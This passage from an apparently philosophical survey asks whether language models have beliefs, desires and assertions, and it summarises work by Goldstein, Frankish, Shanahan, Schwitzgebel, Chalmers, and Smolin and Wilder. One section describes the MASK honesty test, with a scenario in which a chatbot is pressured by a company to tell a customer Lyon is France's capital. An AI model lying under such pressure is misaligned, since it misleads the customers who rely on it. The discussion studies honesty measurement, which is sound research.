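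Representationalists can also examine a model's internal states. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on two models' internal activations to predict which tasks they would choose. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe found often led the models to complete a different task. A state that both predicts and changes choices plays an important part of the role of a desire, although the paper suggests that it may belong to the persona rather than the model.

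### Agents whose desires are written down

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim about what they call language agents, which combine a language model with files that record, in ordinary English, what the agent has observed and what it wants. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal and a summary of recent events to the language model, which wrote a plan for the day. The agent then went round the town inviting everyone, asked what they wanted to do there, and used their suggestions.

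They argue that almost every leading account would grant this agent a desire to hold the party:

- For a dispositionalist like Stalnaker, it acts in ways that would bring the party about if its beliefs were true.
- For an interpretationist, little else would explain why it has all those conversations.
- For a representationalist like Fodor, it stores a sentence that says what it wants, and the sentence helps to cause what it does.
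- For a functionalist like Lewis, its states interact much as common sense says that beliefs and desires do.

They don't extend the argument to a language model on its own, whose desires they think may not be stable enough.

On some accounts, the agent may not have desires. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent without consciousness has none. Psychofunctionalists may find the agent's workings too unlike ours. Schroeder's theory also seems to count against the agent having desires, because a successful party wouldn't strengthen whatever led to it. The agent would remember the party, but its underlying model wouldn't change.

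Another objection is that the argument would also give desires to fictional characters. A novelist can give a character goals and work out what the character would do next, yet the character doesn't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a character is like a puppet, because any explanation of what a puppet does has to include someone else's thoughts about what it is doing. No person thinks through each of the party planner's conversations in this way, but perhaps the language model does. If the model has beliefs about what such a character would say next, then the planner is a puppet by their own test. So they seem able to credit the planner with desires only if the model has no such beliefs.

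The sentence in the file is what the agent would say if someone asked what it wanted. In Smallville it matches what the agent does because the program feeds it into every plan, but the two could differ. Suppose the file said that the planner wanted to insult her guests, and the language model, trained to be polite, kept writing friendly invitations. The file would then be like the smoker's remark to her doctor, although the smoker might act on hers in some small way, such as by buying gum.

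## Whether a chatbot's statements are assertions that express beliefs

A user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, and it answers, "Paris is the capital of France." An intellectualist can infer a belief from this sentence only if it means something, the chatbot asserts it, and the assertion is sincere.

A functionalist doesn't depend on these steps, since Malcolm's dog seems to have beliefs although it asserts nothing. If the chatbot's sentence were not an assertion, the intellectualist would lose her evidence, but the chatbot might still believe that Paris is the capital of France.

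### Whether anyone can hold the chatbot to its answer

Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) sets two requirements for being able to make assertions. The speaker must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to describe how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further, for example on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. Butlin and Viebahn think that a model fresh from pre-training fails the first requirement. It may well continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but continuing a text is not the same as describing France. A model fine-tuned for "groundedness"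 or "correctness" may meet the first requirement, but it still fails the second.

Users complain about chatbots' wrong answers and often get a correction, which may look like a sanction. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes being responsive to norms from taking on a commitment. A model can be responsive to norms, in that it adjusts what it says when someone challenges it. But a person who asserts something also treats it as a commitment that others can hold her to, and Leighton denies that models do this. Developers can also penalise wrong answers during training, but an engineer who recalibrates a thermometer isn't punishing it for a false report. Someone who thinks that retraining is a sanction has to explain how it differs from recalibration.

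Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that she can have a refund. The airline may have asserted this through the chatbot, much as it could through a spokesman. In that case, the statement shows what the airline is committed to but provides little evidence of what the chatbot believes.

### Whether the chatbot cooperates with its user

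Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same verdict by a different route. He uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word in a shared inquiry. His argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her listener. She is disposed to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
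2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making assertions requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari gives a moral argument for the second premise, that a chatbot has no discursive respect for its users. The premise can look doubtful because developers train chatbots to give users what they ask for. He argues that when a joint activity depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from a partner's respect ought to return it, since otherwise he is "mooching". If a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it respect too. Almotahari thinks that they don't, and concludes that it has no such respect for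 them.

This will not persuade someone who is unsure what models are like, since she will probably be just as unsure what people owe them. She could also say that a chatbot has the disposition to serve its user's goals but lacks the moral standing. Almotahari would answer that the disposition without the standing can't play the role of respect, and so can't support assertion in his sense.

Even if Almotahari is right, his conclusion has little bearing on belief. He suggests that models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, by indicating something rather than informing anyone of it. But a sentence that reliably indicates that Paris is the capital of France must come from some state that carries this information. A functionalist will want to know what else that state does, such as whether the model uses it to work out where the French parliament meets.

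### Whether the sentence means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object more radically that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack the required attitudes. If so, the chatbot has said nothing about France, not even something false or unsupported.

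Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main examples concern a speaker called Sita. She sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners reasonably understood it differently.

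Other words work similarly. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" leaves open who was wearing the glasses and whose they were.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to every expression, including sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" that seem to leave less room for doubt. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and different conventions could have given it any number of meanings. Conventions alone don't determine what a speaker's words mean, because a speaker may belong to more than one community. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. If Sita belongs to both communities, her intention determines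 which English she is speaking. But she can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians who have no way of knowing that she means this.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys the replies. Many draw on Kripke's view that a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses links it to the occasion when someone first gave that thing the name. People can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, so perhaps a model can refer to Paris because it learned the word from people who were connected to the city. Kripke thought that each new user must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass a name on.

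These replies work better for "Paris" than for "bat". When Sita repeats a remark that she overheard about a bat, without knowing which kind the speaker meant, the speaker's intention determines which kind her remark is about. A model learned "bat" from millions of speakers who used it in both senses, so deferring to all of them doesn't determine which one it means. But the model usually has context too, and at each step it adjusts its internal representation of a word in light of the surrounding text. If it writes that a bat is stuck in the window and then explains how to free the animal without being bitten, its processing has presumably distinguished the two meanings. A functionalist and a sceptic disagree about whether the state that does this is an intention.

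Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is therefore weak evidence against model belief. One of its premises is that models lack the relevant attitudes, which they support by pointing out that models learn only from text and process it very differently from us. The argument's conclusion gives someone who doubts this premise no reason to accept it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by reading a model's outputs.

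### A name that nobody had used before

A photocopied page has meaning even though the photocopier has no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald ask whether the same could be true of everything a language model writes. They use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that models transmit human knowledge without having beliefs, desires or intentions.

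An obvious problem for bibliotechnism is that models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. Lederman and Mahowald first show how a defender could respond. Suppose a program takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because the program copied the name from people who used it and reliably preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. A language model does something far more complicated, but its text is also intelligible because people wrote intelligible text. On this view, a chatbot can produce the meaningful sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without having any attitudes.

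New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Since nobody had called him this before, the name can't have got its reference from the training data. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names parts that didn't exist until it drew them, and then describes the picture.

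A defender of bibliotechnism could look for the missing intention in some human being. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- The people whose feedback trained the model. But they expect that a model without this training could do the task well enough to have an equal claim to be meaningful.
- The people who built it. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's words meant something.
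- The user who typed the request. But a computer that produced prompts at random might happen to produce this one, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. This is the most promising candidate, but it proves too much. If a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before wet weather, people could learn something from the noise, but it would not be a word.

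On the standard theory, someone who introduces a name has to intend to refer to something with it. Models can meet this requirement if they have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names from models as some evidence that models have attitudes, at least as interpretationists understand them. Interpretationists hold that a system has attitudes if attributing them predicts its behaviour accurately, in a wide range of circumstances, and without much calculation. For example, if a user mentions that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may say that Lu teaches students and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what the user said.

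Lederman and Mahowald thus share Hattiangadi and Schoubye's assumption that a new name needs an intention behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are confident that models have no intentions, so they must deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald find it more obvious that the name refers, though they have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies it.

How the model uses the name afterwards probably matters more than the fact that it invented it. A user could ask where Marion Starlight was born and what he thought of Danton. If the answers fit Robespierre, the model is keeping track of one person under a new label and using other information it has about him. If they fit a different revolutionary each time, the name was only a plausible string of letters. Lederman and Mahowald accept something like this test, since they say an interpretationist should stop attributing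 beliefs to a model whose answers are inconsistent enough.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that any user can observe ChatGPT understanding and answering a question, such as what the capital of France is. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, we reliably recognise such acts in other people, so we have a strong initial justification for recognising them here. An answer makes sense only as part of a network of other states, because answering a question requires believing something about the subject and intending to reply. Our reason for saying that the chatbot answered is therefore also a reason for saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever add that the argument does not assume functionalism.

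The weak point is the initial observation about what we naturally say about a chatbot. Weizenbaum's secretary would probably have said that ELIZA, his imitation psychiatrist, answered her, but Lederman and Mahowald say that a few simple rules explain the program's behaviour better than beliefs do. What we naturally say can therefore be wrong, and we have to look at more than the chatbot's answer to find out whether it is.

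One can also reverse the argument from the network. If answering requires wanting to tell someone something, and the chatbot has no such desire, then it has not answered. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, holds a view much like this, except that he accepts that the chatbot has beliefs.

Frankish uses Dennett's intentional stance to give language models the benefit of the doubt. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, it said that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author, Balzac, was married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On another trial the model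 said the wedding was in Paris, but he doesn't think such lapses make the stance useless.

Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and persuade each other because they are social creatures who depend on one another. A language model has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for fun or company. The simplest explanation of the computer's moves is that it wants to play chess.

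In the same way, Frankish says, a language model wants only to play the "chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that would be cooperative by human standards, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. When ChatGPT says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, it is making what it believes is a good move, not asserting, advising or warning. It believes the move is good because it believes that Balzac was married there and that the information is relevant. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and one basic desire.

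On Frankish's view, we can infer a belief when a model writes "Paris is the capital of France", even though the sentence isn't an assertion. The inference depends on the rules in force. Under the normal rules, a true answer is a good move, so the answer shows what the model takes to be true. If the user asks for an alternative history in which Lyon is the capital, the same model will write "Lyon" without any change in its beliefs.

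One objection is that a player of this game needs beliefs only about sentences. The model might believe that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to write, and have no beliefs about Balzac. Frankish suspects that we would predict the same replies whether we attributed beliefs about Balzac to the model or only beliefs about sentences. If so, someone who cares only about prediction has no reason to choose between the two descriptions. A representationalist could still ask whether the model's internal states represent people and towns or only patterns of words.

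Frankish also explains that we shouldn't treat people as players of the chat game because what they say is connected to everything else they do, and we have to attribute many desires to them to make sense of it all. The systems he was writing about only exchange text. A coding agent does more than talk, so his reason for attributing more desires to people gives some support to attributing more to the agent.

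### What training and mistakes can show

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues for caution in treating a chatbot's statements as expressions of belief. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might say that both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could check an atlas if she disagreed. BOT's model only produces words that are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about the world.

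Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the whole system. He thinks it makes no more sense to say that the bare model believes something than that an encyclopedia does. The whole system could have beliefs in principle, but only if it could revise them in light of evidence from the world. BOT can't do this. Fine-tuning makes little difference in his view, because the result is still a model of which words are likely, adjusted towards words people approve of.

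In a short 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan said that his concern in the original paper was how we use words like "believes". He rejected many readers' interpretation of the paper as a claim that language models are nothing more than predictors of text. His account fits the original paper, in which he took no position on what belief is and asked whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about how a system works. Between the two papers, he and two colleagues suggested describing chatbots as playing roles, so that we can use everyday psychological words without taking them literally.

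Unlike BOT, many chatbots can now search for a source, compare it with their first answer and correct themselves. Shanahan discussed early systems of this kind and thought they made talk of belief more compelling, though he stressed how unlike people they remained. His condition about evidence therefore counts less against current chatbots than it did against BOT, unless the evidence has to come from living among other speakers in a shared world.

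Others have challenged his view of training. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from a model's training to predict text that predicting text is all it does. The inference leaves out fine-tuning, and the task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the logical point by noting that Michael Jordan's being a basketball player doesn't imply that he is *just* a basketball player. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on people's preferences can select internal states because they help produce accurate answers. If so, those states acquire the function of representing the world, which would also help a model meet Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement.

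Sceptics about model belief also point to models' mistakes. A model that can solve advanced mathematics problems may fail a variation on the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Cappelen and Dever reply that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because they forget what happened 742 days ago. Human reasoning can be fragile too, since people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner report that language models show the same bias.

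In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine two arguments for deflationism (scepticism about models having minds), one based on fragile performance and the other on how training produced the behaviour. They conclude that neither is decisive. They defend the modest position that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models gives us some reason to think that they have them, though further evidence could overturn it. They recommend more caution about consciousness, which requires more of a system than beliefs and desires do.

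This seems right about models in general, but mistakes can still count against a particular belief. If a chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France when the user asks directly, but names Lyon when the user asks where the French president works, it is hard to say that the chatbot believes Paris is the capital, though the mistake doesn't show that it has no beliefs. Facts about training can also count against a particular belief. If we learn that the model was trained on one sentence about Paris thousands of times and can only repeat it, we can explain its answer without attributing a belief to it.

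### What an honesty test counts as a belief

To tell whether a model lies, researchers have to decide what it believes. In 2025 Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a test meant to separate honesty from accuracy. They ask a model about a fact in neutral conversations, where it has no evident reason to say anything false, and count a consistent answer as its belief. They also put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. If its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, they count the statement as a lie.

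Suppose a travel company tells a chatbot to sell "capital city breaks" in Lyon, and a customer asks whether Lyon is really the capital of France. The results would be scored like this:

| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Accurate under pressure? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | Lyon | No | No |
| Lyon | Lyon | No | Yes |
| Lyon | Paris | Yes | No |

The third model is mistaken but honest, and the fourth gives an answer that happens to be true but contradicts its answers elsewhere. A test that checked only whether answers were true would misjudge the honesty of both. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

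The test relies on something close to intellectualism, because it assumes that what a model says in suitable conditions settles what it believes. Requiring a neutral setting serves the same purpose as requiring a human speaker to be sincere. Kripke's strengthened principle makes a similar allowance for people who hold back out of shyness or secrecy. A functionalist can accept the neutral answer as good evidence of a belief, but not as the definition of one.

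The neutral setting may not be free of pressure either. Fine-tuning rewards answers that people like, so a model may give an answer because it is popular. Asking several times would not reveal this, because the same influence would affect every answer. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that models can't make assertions, a model that tells the customer "Lyon" hasn't lied in the ordinary sense. But its two answers still contradict each other, and that matters to a customer who books the wrong holiday.

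A functionalist would also check how the model uses the fact. A tester could ask a model with access to a booking system to arrange a visit to the French parliament, without mentioning capitals. If the model says "Paris" in every neutral conversation but books a train to Lyon, MASK would still record a belief that Paris is the capital, although that belief had no effect on the booking.

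## Whether one degree of belief predicts a language model's answers and decisions

If a language model says "Paris" in conversation and then books a train to Lyon, it fails one test of whether it acts on what it says. Researchers who want to run many such tests need a name for what they are testing, but calling it "belief" raises the disputed question of whether language models can have beliefs. Two philosophers have proposed terms that researchers can use without settling that question.

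### Belief* and quasi-belief

Schwitzgebel holds that full belief involves conscious experience, and he expects people to disagree for a long time about whether machines are conscious. They will still need to describe what machines are likely to do. In his example, a nurse's assistant robot rolls straight to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, although someone has since moved them. It is natural to say that the robot thinks they are there. For such cases he defines belief*, which requires the behaviour typical of a belief, and the cognitive dispositions that one can describe in terms of behaviour, but no experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it roughly meets five conditions:

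1. When someone asks directly, it consistently answers that Paris is the capital.
2. It frequently says so, or says things that fit, when the fact bears on something else it is writing, such as where the French parliament meets.
3. It rarely denies that Paris is the capital or claims not to know, and it rarely denies anything that plainly follows from this and its other beliefs*.
4. When the fact and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly writes that too, or enters a state that makes it easier to write later.
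5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the fact.

Schwitzgebel left the conditions vague on purpose. He thinks an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

On many subjects, the models he tried did not meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes answered that waffles are better than eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He did find the models' answers about Paris very stable. The models date from early 2025, and he expected the situation to change fast, so his examples are a poor guide to later models.

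In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that the systems people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an observer using an appropriate scheme of interpretation could interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so someone can agree that a chatbot has the quasi-belief that Paris is the capital of France and remain undecided about whether it believes this.

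Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", meaning that even simple systems can have them. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has a quasi-belief about the flat's shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers far simpler things than the ones we care about. By this standard, even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He adds that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if a user tells it to play a villain, which suggests to him that they are predictions suited to a context rather than psychological states.

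The villain is a weak example, because an actor who plays a villain also stops saying what he believes. Frankish's chatbot writes "Lyon" in an alternative history without any change in its beliefs. But Congdon is right that the term is useful only if the behaviour is consistent enough. Chalmers thinks a consistent core is enough and that current models have one, though they may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where their answers are unstable. Only experiments can settle how large that core is.

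### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief, which they inferred from some of a model's answers, would predict its other answers. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One patient was a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of heart disease.
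- **Werewolf.** In this party game, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The model reads the transcript of a game between leading language models, up to some point, as a player who is not a werewolf would see it. It then judges whether another player is one.
- **Survey experiments.** The model reads what two groups of participants saw and judges whether the first group gave a higher average answer. In one experiment, people read about either rising share prices or a telephone company's awards, and then rated how well blue-collar workers had done in the past year.

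For each case, a model answered sixteen prompts. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number between 0 and 1, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One of these left the model to judge when to act. The remaining twelve gave it a rule, in one of three framings and at one of four levels. At one level, the three framings for the kidney patient were:

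| Framing | When to act |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent |
| Costs | Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |

The same decision is best in each of these for anyone who cares only about the average result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. More generally, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

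These prompts state the penalties for mistakes, so the model's decisions are less ambiguous than the refusal to buy a ticket for 40. If the model weighs its mistakes by those penalties, its decisions depend only on what it believes.

### From a degree of belief to a decision

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden degree of belief z. They assume that each of the model's answers, including its stated probability, reflects z imperfectly, so they do not equate z with any one answer. They used about four-fifths of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on z. For each remaining case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. A teacher could do something similar by estimating a pupil's ability from half of an exam and predicting her marks on the other half.

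The method needs limits on how answers can depend on z. Wilder observes in *do llms have beliefs* that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. Likewise, a single number could encode any set of sixteen answers if the code were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder took two conditions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's probabilities and decisions are consistent. The first is that a belief should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. The second is that the chance of acting should never fall as the belief rises.

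The formulas use odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of those odds. For each kind of decision j,

logit Pr(the model acts) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z).

Here βⱼ, which must be positive, measures how sensitive the decision is to the belief, and αⱼ moves the point at which the model starts to act. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, so that value of z is the threshold it actually uses, whatever the prompt told it. When the prompt asks for a number, the formula is

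stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This means that the numbers vary around an average of z and cluster more tightly when φ is larger. It also puts z on the same scale as the stated probabilities.

To predict decisions under a framing the method had not seen, Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for every framing and added the threshold τ that the prompt implies:

logit Pr(the model acts) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

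In this version, α is a general bias towards acting. Without bias, the odds of acting are the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of τ, raised to the power β.

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.6, and the prompt implies a threshold of 1/3. The odds of 0.6 are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the odds of 1/3 are 0.5, so the ratio is 3. At a sensitivity of 1, the odds of screening are 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75. At a sensitivity of 4, they are 3⁴ = 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.99. The same calculation for two other degrees of belief gives:

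| Degree of belief | Chance of screening, sensitivity 1 | Chance of screening, sensitivity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

A model with low sensitivity often screens patients it rates as low-risk and doesn't screen others it rates as high-risk, while a model with high sensitivity nearly follows a fixed rule.

### How well the predictions worked

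Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from their stated probabilities, and their stated probabilities from their decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions were good in all three domains. One measure was how often the prediction correctly ranked a pair of cases in which the model gave different answers. Guessing would score 0.5, and the capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The inferred belief also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They were more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

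Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two hidden numbers and letting answers depend on z in more flexible ways. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, so one number was enough, at least for these tasks. A second number should have helped if the models had one state behind their statements and another behind their decisions, as some pluralists think people do.

The harder tests used situations the method had no examples of. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, for instance using thresholds and costs to predict bets. They did the same with the three domains, and then tested a new framing and a new domain together. For the most capable models, predictions based on other decisions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Predictions were less accurate when Werewolf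 was the new domain and the only evidence was the model's statements of probability. For weaker models, predictions were much less accurate than in the original test.

These results are the study's best evidence that "belief" is a useful description. Given enough examples, a statistical method could learn, without any mention of belief, that two familiar prompts tend to get matching answers. But the study had no examples of how these models respond to bets. It predicted their bets by assuming they would act on the same degree of belief in the way the odds required.

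The capable models also came closer to using the thresholds they were given. Of the three models Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra was the closest, while Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B were further off. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a model that counted losses double would accept the two-to-one bet only if its degree of belief were above 0.5 instead of 1/3. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether it should.

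Next, they tested how much of z they could recover just by asking the model for a probability. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success that all the other answers gave together. For example, if chance were 0.50, the other answers together scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the proportion would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

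This result supports relying on a model's words, which an intellectualist might welcome, but the reason is a functionalist one. The stated probability is a good measure of the belief because it predicts the model's decisions. If GPT-5.6 Terra stated probabilities just as fluently but its decisions were unrelated to them, nobody would have grounds to treat the numbers as a measure of anything beyond what the model says.

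Another check compares the model's decisions with the truth. Suppose z is 0.2 for each patient in a group, and the model recommends screening some of them. If those patients have kidney disease more often than the rest of the group, the model must have used some information that z leaves out. For highly capable models, Smolin and Wilder found this effect to be small on average, below 5 per cent in relative terms.

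The comparison between models isn't perfectly even, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a computer could read all sixteen of a model's answers. They kept nearly every case for most models, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If those cases were easier for Llama than the excluded ones, the results may overstate its coherence.

### Thinking the same case through more than once

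A capable model often writes out reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to test whether a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons. They took 30 cases from each domain and tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times without giving a number, then stated a probability five times from each piece of reasoning. This produced 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model in each domain.

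The five answers that followed the same attempt at reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different attempts. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case. For example, estimates might be higher after reasoning that emphasized the patient's age than after reasoning that emphasized his normal weight.

In a second experiment, which included decisions, the models reasoned about each case twenty times and answered all sixteen prompts each time. Smolin and Wilder then predicted a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions, using answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning usually still had some predictive value, but answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted better,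 sometimes much better.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish what a model believes in general from what it believes after a particular stretch of reasoning. This seems natural, since a person can also reach different estimates when thinking about the same patient on two mornings.

### What the predictions leave open

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic about model belief could accept all these results. They claim that attributing beliefs to capable models helps to predict what the models do, not that the models meet every condition for having beliefs. On Chalmers's definition, the results are strong evidence that the models have quasi-beliefs about kidney patients and werewolves. Even the machine with the table of conversations could match these results if the team who compiled the table had been consistent.

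One could also doubt that a single state in the model produces the matching answers. Suppose two good doctors have never met, and one estimates each patient's risk while the other decides which patients to screen. The first doctor's estimates would predict the second's decisions quite well, because both respond to the same facts about the patients. The cases in the main experiment differ greatly, so some of the agreement between a model's answers could likewise come from separate processes that each respond accurately to the facts of the case.

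The reasoning experiment partly addresses this doubt, because a model's stated probability and its decision tended to vary together even when the patient's details stayed the same. But both could come from the text of the reasoning rather than from a hidden state. A representationalist would want to find the belief in the model's internal activations. A dispositionalist wouldn't need that evidence, because on her view a system has the belief if its words and decisions match across enough situations, however it produces them.

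The study covers only a few of those situations. Every question had two possible answers, and every decision was a single choice. No model had to maintain its view of a player through a whole game of Werewolf or revise its estimate when a patient's blood test came back. The study tests the parts of belief's functional role that link belief to assertion and decision more thoroughly than the parts that link new evidence to belief or one belief to another. So it bears on Schwitzgebel's first two conditions, but it doesn't test how stable a belief is when someone disputes it. The decisions were also only text, and nobody screened a patient on a model's recommendation.

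### When models don't act on their confidence

Other researchers have found models whose actions don't match their stated confidence. Measures of a model's confidence are usually tested on fixed sets of questions, as Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They compared such measures with what models did in interactive settings and concluded that the two do not align.

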